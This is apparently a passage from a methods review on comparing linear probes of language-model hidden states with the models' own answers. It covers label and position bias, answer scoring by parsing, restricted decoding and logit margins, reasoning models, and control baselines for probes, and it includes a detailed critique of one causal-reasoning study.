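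In the MMLU experiments of Li and colleagues, adding five standard examples to the prompt raised the position effect from 15.3 to 56.9 points in Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 in DeepSeek-V3.2, but lowered it from 3.6 to 2.2 in GPT-5.2. So examples can introduce position bias even when an experimenter has chosen a larger model to avoid it.

Choosing examples for their similarity to the item creates another risk, that the answer will reflect the examples' labels more than anything the model computed about the item. When Mishra and colleagues put the most similar labelled texts in the prompt, accuracy rose substantially on two of their three tasks. Taking the most common label among those texts, without a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement. It is safer to use the same few examples for every item, with equal numbers of each label, and to repeat the test with the examples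 in another order. The probe should read hidden states from the same prompt, since the examples change those states too.

### Balanced labels and paired items

In three quarters of Wu and Latecki's colour and material questions, the two things shown were different, which rewards a bias towards answering "different". Of the eight models they tested, Qwen3.5 had both the strongest bias towards that answer and the highest overall accuracy, at 79.1%. It scored 97.0% on the different pairs and 25.6% on the identical ones.

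With equal numbers of each label, a model gains nothing by favoring one answer, but its average accuracy can still hide that bias. Hasan and colleagues therefore report a "competence floor", which is the lower of a model's accuracy on items where "Yes" is right and its accuracy on items where "No" is right. Always giving the same answer scores 0, and guessing at random scores 0.5. Qwen3-0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8% but a floor of only 0.095, because it was right on about 94% of the "Yes" items and 9.5% of the "No" items. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Leaving out the negated questions raised this only to ten, so confusing negatives were not the main reason for the low floors.

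Even with balanced labels, a probe may be able to predict the label from length or style, for example if the true statements come from an encyclopedia and people wrote the false ones for the experiment. Paired items address this by changing only what makes the statement true or false. "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Chile", for instance, have the same form and nearly the same words. Pairs also allow a stricter score for the model, the share of pairs in which it gets both items right. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure, and always giving the same answer scores 0%.

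The edit used to make an item false can give away its label. If the experimenter makes every false item by inserting "not", a probe that detects "not" will predict the label perfectly. A classifier given only the words will reveal this problem, provided that it can also pick up word order.

### A worked case: causal questions that contradict common sense

Ding and Zhang (2026) ran into most of these problems in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They used 80 causal puzzles from CLadder in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of puzzles that agree with common sense, then applied them unchanged to the contradictory ones. Across eight models (Mistral-7B and seven sizes of Qwen2.5), probe accuracy was at least 0.969, while the accuracy of the models' Yes/No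 answers was between 0.350 and 0.525.

A tendency to favour one word explains the models' scores better than Ding and Zhang's conclusion that the models work out what the evidence supports and then fall back on common sense when they answer. A model that followed common sense on these questions would get nearly all of them wrong, but these models got about half wrong. Qwen2.5-7B also scored just 0.537 on puzzles where common sense gives the right answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "Yes" to every question and scored 0.475, exactly the share of questions whose right answer was "Yes". Mistral-7B answered "Yes" 95% of the time and the largest Qwen model 92.5%.

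#### Changing the format

They then asked about the same kind of contradictory puzzle in several ways. The ordinary question was "Did *c* cause *e*?", with a Yes/No answer. Another version asked about a "real" cause. In the A/B version, the model chose between *c* → *e* and *e* → *c*. Accuracy on 80 items was as follows:

| Format | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/No, "real" cause | 0.113 | 0.237 |
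| Yes/No, ordinary question | 0.263 | 0.688 |
| Arrow notation | 0.713 | 0.975 |
| A/B choice of direction | 0.988 | 1.000 |

At face value, the model failed only when asked in one way. The 7-billion-parameter model got about three quarters of the ordinary questions wrong, but when given two directions to choose from, it almost always picked the right one. An experimenter who had tried only the first format would have reported that the information never reaches the answer. The word "real" may also have changed the question's meaning, since a model could reasonably take the question to be about the actual world instead of the one in the puzzle.

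The comparison has a serious flaw because the right answer always came first. It was "Yes" in every Yes/No question and "A" in every A/B question, so a model that always chose "A" would have scored 1.000. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't always choose "A". It did so only about 38% of the time when the options were "A. Yes, *c* causes *e*" and "B. No, *c* does not cause *e*". But it could still have favoured the first of two arrows, or the arrow that matched the order of the names in the puzzle. Reversing the options on half the items would have settled this. The low score of 0.263 is just as ambiguous, because it is the rate at which the model said "Yes". On the original CLadder questions, the model had said "Yes" about 70% of the time.

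In an attempted fix, worked examples with written-out reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the "real" cause question from 0.113 to 0.787. Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a general rule that the examples convey. But the test again had no items whose right answer was "No", so we can't tell from the score whether the model applied the evidence or just became more likely to say "Yes".

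In the better-controlled items, the correct answer was sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". These items were six families of 24 puzzles in which one thing directly causes another, both have a common cause, or they merely occur together. Qwen2.5-14B answered "Yes" to all the direct cases and "No" to all the others, and the probe was also right every time. Mistral-7B did the same. This is good evidence that the models can tell causation from association, but it also means that the gap between the probe and the models' ordinary Yes/No answers disappeared on these better-controlled items.

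#### What the probe may have read

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label in their main experiment partly coincides with the format of the question. This seems to arise because the probe judged two versions of each question, one with cause and effect reversed, while the model answered only one. The probe's training set contained 80 questions and the same 80 reversed. Its accuracy of 0.969 is 155 out of 160 and can't be a score out of 80, whereas the Yes/No accuracies can. A probe could do well on both versions by detecting that a question names the two things in the opposite order from the puzzle.

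They tested whether the probe could have memorised its training data by giving each type of cause and effect a random label and training new probes on those labels. The new probes averaged between 0.64 and 0.69, well below the real probes, so memorising particular topics does not explain the result. But a question and its reverse received the same random label, so this check cannot detect a probe that relies on word order.

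Ding and Zhang reworded the questions using five templates, including a passive one and a Chinese one, and trained a new probe for each. Every probe reached at least 0.963, and the gap remained, ranging from 0.262 to 0.456. When they applied a probe trained on one template to another, accuracy averaged 0.672 and sometimes fell to chance. Something can be read from the activations in every version, but its form varies, as one would expect if the probes depended partly on wording. Transfer to another set of causal puzzles reached 0.844 and 0.913 at layer 24, but only 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16. Ding and Zhang picked layer 24 after seeing these scores.

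#### Erasing and replacing hidden states

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses what the probe reads, Ding and Zhang deleted the direction in its layer-27 hidden states along which a question and its reverse differ most. The difference between the model's next-token probabilities for the two questions, measured by KL divergence, fell by 96.3%. Deleting a random direction changed it by 0.7%, and deleting one fitted to nonsense puzzles lowered it by 31.7%.

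This is partly to be expected, because deleting the main difference between two states just before the output should make the outputs alike, whatever the difference represents. LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to read a label, lowered the divergence by only 21.6%, so the deleted direction probably carried more than the causal answer. Moving the hidden state along the direction, instead of deleting the direction, changed Yes/No accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

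In another experiment, Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the last token's hidden state at layer 27 with one from a common-sense question that it had answered correctly. The model then gave the right answer to 24 of the 42, compared with 13 when the replacement came from a random question. They take this as evidence that the layer holds enough information to correct the answer. But layer 27 is the model's last, so no later layer can bring in information from other tokens, and replacing the state there makes the model give the other question's answer. The 24 successes should therefore be the cases where the two questions happened to have the same right answer, and they are not evidence about the information in the original hidden state. Replacing the state at layer 8 or 16 would have been more informative, because the probes worked there and later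 layers could still use the original prompt.

The samples are also small, with 80 questions for the main result, 42 for the replacements, 30 pairs for the deletion and 24 puzzles in each controlled family. With 80 questions, an accuracy of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.39 to 0.61, so the differences between most of the models' Yes/No scores could easily be due to chance. The difference between 0.263 and 0.988 is far too large to be chance, but more questions would help explain it only if some of them had "No" or "B" as the right answer.

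## When and how to score the answer

After writing the question, the experimenter has to decide what counts as the model's answer. The obvious method is to let the model write freely and parse its response into one of the options. The experimenter can instead restrict decoding to the options or, if there are only two, record the margin between them, which also shows how close the choice was. Timing matters too, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a probe can read the hidden states at any point in that process.

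### Deriving the margin

Let *h* be the final hidden state after rescaling, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the output weights for "Yes" and "No", each a single token. The margin is then

*m* = *w*₁ · *h* − *w*₂ · *h* = (*w*₁ − *w*₂) · *h* = *u* · *h*

where *u* is the difference between the two output vectors. The restricted answer is therefore the sign of *m*.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If *h* = (2, 1), *w*₁ = (1.5, 0.4) and *w*₂ = (0.9, 0.8), the logits are 3.4 and 2.6. Subtracting the weights first gives *u* = (0.6, −0.4), and *u* · *h* = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the answer is "Yes".

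The softmax uses the same divisor for every token, so the divisor cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. The margin therefore also equals ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Anyone who can see those two probabilities can calculate the margin without access to *h*.

The margin has the same form as a linear probe, *θ* · *h* + *b*, with *u* in place of *θ* and zero in place of *b*. A probe on the same hidden state could learn *u* as its weights, so a well-trained one should rank items about as well as the margin, or better. The probe can also learn a different cutoff, and a bad cutoff can lower accuracy even when the ranking is good (see "Telling a shifted decision threshold from missing information").

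### Six items scored three ways

In this invented example, a model judges six statements, and the parser takes the last "yes" or "no" in the text.

| Statement | Text the model writes | Parsed answer | Margin | Restricted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. True | "Yes." | Yes | 2.5 | Yes |
| 2. True | "No single source proves it, but yes." | Yes | −0.4 | No |
| 3. True | "I can't verify that." | none | 1.1 | Yes |
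| 4. False | "No." | No | −2.8 | No |
| 5. False | "Yes." | Yes | 0.6 | Yes |
| 6. False | "It depends on the year." | none | −0.9 | No |

The parsed answers are right on three statements (1, 2 and 4) and the restricted answers on four (1, 3, 4 and 6). The true statement has the higher margin in eight of the nine true-false pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. In the remaining pair, statement 2 (true) scores below statement 5 (false). A probe that got five statements right and also had an AUC of 0.89 would beat the parsed answers by two statements and the restricted answers by one, but would only match the margins.

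The parsed answer is the best guide to what a user would see. Restricted decoding gets a choice even when the model would have avoided one, so it matches a probe more closely. The margin is closer still to the probe's score, but it is misleading when the first token isn't really the answer, as with statement 2. An experimenter can record all three in a single run by saving the two logits and letting the model finish its reply.

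Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared free and constrained answers from eleven open-weight models on five text-classification tasks. The choice of method rarely changed accuracy significantly, but it had a large effect on how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Confidence calculated from the label probabilities had an average AUC of 0.74 to 0.77, while confidence stated in the output or estimated by repeated sampling reached only 0.57 to 0.66. Discarding the margin therefore loses useful information even when the answers are the same.

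### Replies that don't parse

Statements 3 and 6 have no parsed answer. Cook and Song count such replies as wrong, as does *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges. *ABCD* (2026), on biases in multiple-choice tests, substitutes a random answer. An experimenter can also drop them. Suppose 20 of 100 yes-or-no replies don't parse and 60 of the other 80 are right. Accuracy is 60% if the 20 count as wrong, about 70% with random answers, and 75% without them. The probe classifies all 100 items, so an experimenter who drops the 20 replies must also drop those items from the probe's score. The remaining items may be unusually easy or uncontroversial.

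Some of these failures are unrelated to the property being tested. The main extraction rule in *ABCD* worked on over 95% of replies from most models, but on only 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.

A parser can also find the wrong answer. *SLMJury* searches multiple-choice replies from the end, to find the model's final choice rather than options it considered earlier. That works for statement 2, but it would return B for "The answer is A, not B". Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested several parsers on hand-labelled replies to opinion-survey questions. Simple string matching was right 55% of the time, and a language model with four examples in its prompt was right 72% of the time. Training that model on 80 labelled replies raised its accuracy to 96%, and training it on 1,000 raised it to 99%. Labelling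 a few dozen replies by hand is therefore a quick way to check whether the parser works.

### When the first token isn't the answer

Restricted decoding and the margin usually treat the first token of the reply as the answer. In 2024, Wang and colleagues checked this for six chat models by comparing the highest-scoring option letter at the first token with the choice in the full reply. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.2% for Llama 2 70B. Some replies began with a word such as "Sure", and others were refusals. Scoring the full reply instead of the first token raised the 7B model's accuracy from 34.9% to 41.0%.

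Two scoring methods can produce similar totals and still disagree on many questions. One version of Mistral 7B scored 53.6% by its text and 53.2% by its first token, yet the two methods gave different answers on 10.2% of the questions. This discrepancy is serious for a test that compares a probe and an answer item by item.

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's first token can be a valid letter without being its answer, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". They start the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. Over 14 benchmarks, this raised average accuracy for all eight models they tested, by between 1.8 points for Ministral-8B and 25.9 points for Gemma 2 9B. On MMLU, Gemma 2 9B went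 from 33.9% to 72.1%. Comparing a probe with the lower score could have produced a gap of nearly 40 points that came from reading the wrong token. But prefilling also lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy on a test of moral judgement from 77.5% to 64.3%.

An experimenter can choose the right letter but score the wrong token, because in many vocabularies "D" and "D" with a space in front are separate tokens, each with its own output vector. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper (unrelated to the work on preferences with the same title), tested 15 models on prompts ending in "Answer:". Scoring the token that includes the space gave higher accuracy than putting the space in the prompt and scoring the bare letter. The difference was at most 2.5 points on MMLU, but it changed which model came first, and for Qwen 2.5 72B it exceeded 11 points on a test of story continuations. "Yes" and "No" also have separate tokens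 with and without the space. An experimenter can catch most of these errors by letting the model finish its reply on a sample of items and checking that the text agrees with the sign of the margin.

### Options of several tokens

An option with several tokens has no single logit, so experimenters usually score it by the product of its tokens' probabilities, or by the sum of their logarithms. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows that this scoring favours short options, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The usual correction divides the sum of logarithms by the number of tokens, but that favours options whose later tokens are easy to predict.

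Two of their labels, with invented numbers, show both effects. A model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.30. It gives "Business" 0.10, followed by "&" at 0.90 and "Finance" at 0.95. The product for "Business & Finance" is 0.086, so "Sports" wins. Dividing the logarithm of that product by three is the same as taking its cube root, which gives 0.44, so "Business & Finance" wins even though the model was three times as likely to begin with "Sports".

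According to *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), the uncorrected sums can be converted into the model's own probability distribution over the listed labels, but the length-corrected scores can't be interpreted this way. Cook and Song suggest counting only the tokens at which the listed options diverge. Once the model has written "Business", only one option remains, so "&" and "Finance" don't count and the scores are 0.30 and 0.10. This method performed about as well as scoring whole labels. When two options differ at the first token, it reduces to the margin. "Very positive" and "very negative" share their first token, so the experimenter has to add "very" to the reply and take the margin at the next token.

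Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer to correct an option's score for length and then divide it by the score the option gets when the input is empty or meaningless. Averaged over eight datasets and four models, this beat the next best method by 7.6 points on macro-F1. But it did worse than the plain product on the two datasets with four or five labels, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's score on news topics from 83.8 to 78.0. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a vision-language model, where corrections helped when the right option was shorter and hurt when it was longer.

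With only two or three options, choosing options with the same number of tokens is safer than correcting the scores for length afterwards. Ordinary words that are single tokens work best. Replacing longer labels with letters also makes the lengths equal, but it lowered the accuracy of Cook and Song's models by an average of 3 to 6 points.

### Measuring a preference without asking

The margin still depends on how the model responds to a question. For a few properties, such as grammar, an experimenter can skip the question and compare the probabilities of the sentences themselves.

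Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared the two methods on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differed in one inflection. In the direct test, a model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the other test, it saw both sentences and had to reply "1" or "2" to say which was grammatical. They call the difference the inarticulate gap:

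inarticulate gap = direct accuracy − stated accuracy

These results are for models that had been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Every language has equal weight.

| Model | Direct (%) | Stated (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 67.98 | 54.66 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.43 | 65.55 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.91 | 72.16 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.46 | 74.02 | 5.4 |
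| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.19 | 57.31 | 21.9 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.61 | 54.77 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.14 | 68.67 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.44 | 80.48 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.09 | 82.33 | −6.2 |

The gap shrinks with model size in Gemma 3, but not in every family. It is about 21 points in all three Llama 3 models, which range from 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen 3 it rises to 27.5 points at 8 billion parameters, then drops to 6.5 at 14 billion. The gap also varies by language. In the languages with the least web text, Gemma 3's gap was only 3.5 points at the smallest size and 4.7 at the largest, mainly because direct accuracy in those languages was already low.

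Gemma 4's negative gap seems to come from a drop in the direct score during post-training, not from stated answers that exceed the model's knowledge. Before post-training, the 31-billion-parameter model scored 85.56% on the direct test and 84.38% on the stated one. Post-training lowered the direct score by 9.5 points and the stated score by only 2.1. Part of the drop in the direct score may come from the test itself, since Chen and Jumelet gave post-trained models the sentences in chat format without any instruction, which is an unusual input for a chat model. The two smallest Gemma 4 models still had positive gaps of 9.2 and 11.6 points.

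Direct probabilities are a suitable test of grammar because grammatical text is more common than ungrammatical text. They would be a poor test of truth, since a popular misconception can be more probable than its correction. For most properties, an experimenter has to ask the model a question instead of relying on direct probabilities.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem, before it answers. An experimenter can let the model finish this text or force an answer earlier.

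Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tried this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) with EF-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events from news articles. To force an immediate answer, they began the model's reply with an empty reasoning section followed by the tag that introduces its answer. They ran every question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning. The immediate answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of questions from another news source. On the main set, the model's stated confidence also changed little with reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its average confidence in each question with and without it, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

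Requiring a perfect match would be too strict, because the answers vary even when the model always reasons. When Sarfati and colleagues made the sampling more random in an 8-billion-parameter version of the forecaster, the share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%.

They also divided the questions into thirds by how widely the immediate answer's probability was spread over candidates. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 54% to 56% where the probability was most concentrated, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% where it was most spread out. They conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle third, but accuracy rose just as much in the last third. With about 100 questions in each third, differences this small could also be due to chance.

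Forecasting from articles may need little reasoning, but other tasks need more. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points and tried to predict the final answer with a probe, a forced choice among the letters A to D, and a second language model that read the reasoning so far. On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced choice were accurate from the beginning, well before the second model could tell the answer from the written reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. An immediate forced answer can therefore stand in for the final answer on easy questions, but not on questions that the model has to work out.

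### Reading the next word instead of the decision

While reasoning, a model often names options that it later rejects. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name, and a probe may detect this information. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several named candidates. They selected runs in which the model named a wrong candidate first but eventually answered correctly, and took the hidden state one token before the wrong name. On these states, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer.

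With Qwen3.5-4B, the probes predicted the next name 96.6% of the time (guessing would give 23.4%) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (guessing would give 18.6%). With Llama 3.1 8B, they were right 86.7% and 24.0% of the time. The final answer became readable only just before Qwen wrote it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. An experimenter who looked only at the last position could easily mistake information about the next word for a decision the model had made much earlier.

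The low scores don't prove that the decision was absent. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy on Qwen's final answers to 31.7%. So the probe could detect a fairly weak signal of that kind, but the model might represent its decision in some other way. In another experiment, they replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%. The change in the next name was almost inevitable, since the replacement came from a point where the model was about to write the other name.

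The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with probes that combined information from all the earlier tokens. The probes' accuracy was 62.8 points above the baseline for the final answer and 23.0 points above it for the next option letter. They could predict the final answer even before the reasoning had mentioned any letter. The reason for the reversal is unknown because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed.

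This problem mostly affects claims about when a model's answer became fixed. In an immediate Yes/No test, a probe trained on the true labels gains little from detecting that the model is about to write "Yes", because it would then repeat the model's errors. It could still do better than the model by using a different cutoff, or by learning to reverse the answers of a model that is usually wrong.

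### Matching the answer to the probe position

The probe and the answer should be based on the same preceding text. Otherwise, a difference between them may come from computation that only one of them could use.

| Answer | Where the probe should read |
|---|---|
| Immediate forced answer | The last token before the answer, including any words the experimenter has added to start the reply |
| Forced answer partway through the reasoning | The tokens up to the point where the experimenter cut off the reasoning |
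| Final answer after full reasoning | The end of the reasoning, just before the final answer begins |

A probe at the end of the reasoning has an unfair advantage over an immediate answer, because the model hadn't done that reasoning when it answered. A final answer has the same advantage over a probe at the end of the prompt. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B was right 17.8% of the time when it answered immediately, no better than guessing, and 51.1% of the time after writing out its reasoning. Testing the answer and the probe at different points could therefore create or hide a gap of 33 points.

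An immediate forced answer is the simplest to pair with a probe because no reasoning comes between the question and the answer. After full reasoning, the text has often named the answer already, and a probe may only be reading it there. Cutting the reasoning short avoids some of this, but the match is less exact because Boppana and colleagues had to add a request for an answer at the cut, so the model processed a few more tokens than the probe saw. In the smaller models, forced answers fell further behind the probes as the reasoning went on, possibly because the added request was unlike anything the models would have written themselves. In the same study, ordinary linear probes on a single token were near chance, and only probes that combined many tokens could predict the final answer.

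## Training a probe that makes a fair comparison

A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights. If it is trained on 1,000 labelled items, it has more weights than examples, so it can almost always reproduce every training label, even random ones. Its score is therefore informative only on new items, and even then it can mislead if those items resemble the training items or their wording gives away the label.

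### Fitting the probe

The experimenter trains the probe on the same items and prompt that the model will answer, recording the hidden state at the last token before the answer and fitting a logistic regression at each layer. The prompt should be the same because it affects what a probe can read. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared prompts that asked for no reasoning, a medium amount or a lot. Probes were generally worst at telling right answers from wrong ones with the medium prompt, although the models' accuracy did not drop.

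Regularisation discourages the probe from fitting individual items. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, choose the weights *θ* and constant *b* that maximise

(sum of the log probabilities of the correct labels) − ‖*θ*‖² ÷ 2*γ*

where ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A smaller *γ* forces the weights closer to zero. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, also reduces each hidden state to 16 numbers first, using the directions in which the states vary most. The experimenter has to calculate these directions, and any rescaling, from the training items alone, or information about the test items will leak into the probe.

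### Choosing the layer and splitting the items

Picking the layer with the best test score inflates the result. Suppose a probe has learned nothing, so its accuracy on 100 balanced test items varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If scores were independent across 29 layers, the best would be about 60%. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real effect is smaller, but Kazei warns that leads of a couple of points may come from this selection alone.

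The remedy is to choose the layer using items that are in neither the training set nor the test set. If there are too few items for three sets, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. *Masked by Consensus* divides the items into ten parts and tests on each in turn, splitting the other nine again to choose the regularisation strength. The same inner split can also be used to choose the layer.

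Near-copies, such as "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Chile", should be kept together in either the training set or the test set rather than split at random. The same applies to all items written from one template. Holding out whole topics is a stricter test. Kazei trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly and tested how well they transferred between three sets of questions. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common label, while the leads for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B collapsed. A probe that fails to transfer may still have detected a real signal, but in a form specific to its training questions.

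### Shuffled and control labels

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, train again and check that accuracy falls to chance. If it doesn't, the experimenter has probably used the test items to choose the layer or some other setting. Shuffling every label separately won't reveal whether near-copies are split between the training and test sets, because the copies no longer share a label. To detect that, the experimenter has to assign one random label to each family of near-copies.

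Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control of this second kind. Their probes read the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, and sorted words into 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

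| Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer a linear probe. Training on fewer examples also reduced memorisation, but dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not consistently reduce it.

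Later work disputes what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, so pure memorisation helps more on the control than on the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on control labels, which would have made it the least selective, although another test had suggested the opposite. A probe with a high control score can memorise, but it may not have solved the real task that way. Testing it on held-out words or topics checks this more directly.

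Control labels are most useful when they are designed to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

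### What the words give away

A probe has to beat the best text-only baseline, which shows how well a classifier can do without the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a simple baseline for a probe that detects unsafe prompts. The baseline counts the words in each prompt, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fits the same kind of logistic regression as the probe on the same training items. Other versions use pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, or just the length of the prompt.

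The baseline needs to be trained on as many labels as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. For sentiment, word counts reached 0.83 and probes 0.97, because counting words doesn't reveal that "not bad" is praise. Probes also did better in *Structured but Silent* (2026) on questions with misleading surface cues. But in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), words slightly outperformed hidden states at detecting one type of reasoning step, which models tend to introduce with stock phrases.

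Kazei's results show how small a probe's advantage over a baseline can be. Qwen3-1.7B often failed on questions about events after its training data ended, so a classifier could predict many of its errors from the year in the question. Over 784 questions, the probe beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 points at predicting correct answers, and on obscure questions it was 2.5 points worse. Scores varied by 3 to 6 points between test sets, so neither difference means much. The probe was more useful for telling refusals from wrong answers, where it led by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The comparison was demanding because the baselines could also use the question's difficulty category, which a reader can't always infer from the text.

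A text-only baseline can't prove that a probe's information is absent from the text, because the model computes its hidden states from that text, and a sufficiently powerful text classifier could always match the probe. The baseline can only rule out shortcuts simple enough for it to learn.

### A probe that lost to its baseline

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for traces of the option that a model rejects. Gemma 4 31B was given a description of a network of states and two possible first moves, A and B. The move with the higher logit counted as its choice. The probe then had to pick, from six candidates, a state on the route the model rejected. It scored a point only if it was right in both of two related networks, so random guessing would score 1/36, or 0.028.

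Sion had discarded one target, the last state on the rejected route, after finding that it always coincided with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. For the new target, Sion chose the layer on development data, fixed every setting, and then opened the test set once. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B scored 0.195. A probe score of 0.10 would have been well above chance but only about half the baseline's score.

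In a follow-up, the same kind of probe couldn't identify even a state that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen move, so the earlier failure doesn't show that the model ignores the rejected route. An experimenter therefore needs a positive control, a property that a working probe should be able to read. Simple linear probes passed one such test, reading the same model's choice of A or B with an accuracy of about 0.97 or more.

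### Removing or changing the evidence

If a probe detects whether a conclusion follows from its premises, deleting the premises should reduce its accuracy to chance. If accuracy stays at 80%, the probe is probably relying on the wording of the conclusion. The experimenter should also train a new probe on the shortened items, because the old one may fail only because these prompts differ from its training data.

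Changing the evidence keeps the prompts more alike. Sion needed this because a better probe could use a new shortcut. There were only two candidate states at the relevant step, so the probe could identify the chosen one and name the other. A control that did this scored 0.818, against 0.688 for the probe. Sion then built pairs of networks in which the chosen route and the candidates stayed the same but the right answer switched. A classifier that uses only what stays the same must give the same answer for both networks in a pair, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. The new probe scored 0.521, not significantly better than chance (*p* = 0.18), although it passed its positive controls at 0.886 and 0.756.

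With paired items, guessing gets both right 25% of the time only if the two guesses are independent. If the items have opposite labels, a probe that always gives opposite answers but assigns them at random gets both right 50% of the time. Sion found in simulations that testing such a probe against 25% would produce a false positive every time, and switched to accuracy on single items.

### Another model reading the same text

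Training a probe on a second model tests whether the label depends on the model under study. If the label is a fact about the item, such as which of two numbers is larger, it isn't a problem if the second probe succeeds, because any competent reader can work out the answer. But its success is a problem if the experimenter claims that a model has special access to its own state, for example that it can tell when it is about to make a mistake.

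*Masked by Consensus* tested that claim. Any two of its models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, which helps to explain why one model's hidden states could predict another's errors. When the models disagreed, a model's own states had a small advantage on factual questions but not on maths. With a larger fourth model in the comparison, the advantage on facts was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC. The probes were trained on all items, and only the test set was restricted to disagreements. A probe trained on disagreements alone could have learned to detect when the other model was right and give the opposite answer.

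### The model has had less training: comparing two numbers

None of these controls addresses the main objection to the comparison, which is that the probe has learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the model usually gets a question and perhaps one example. Some of the gap between them may therefore be due to the labels.

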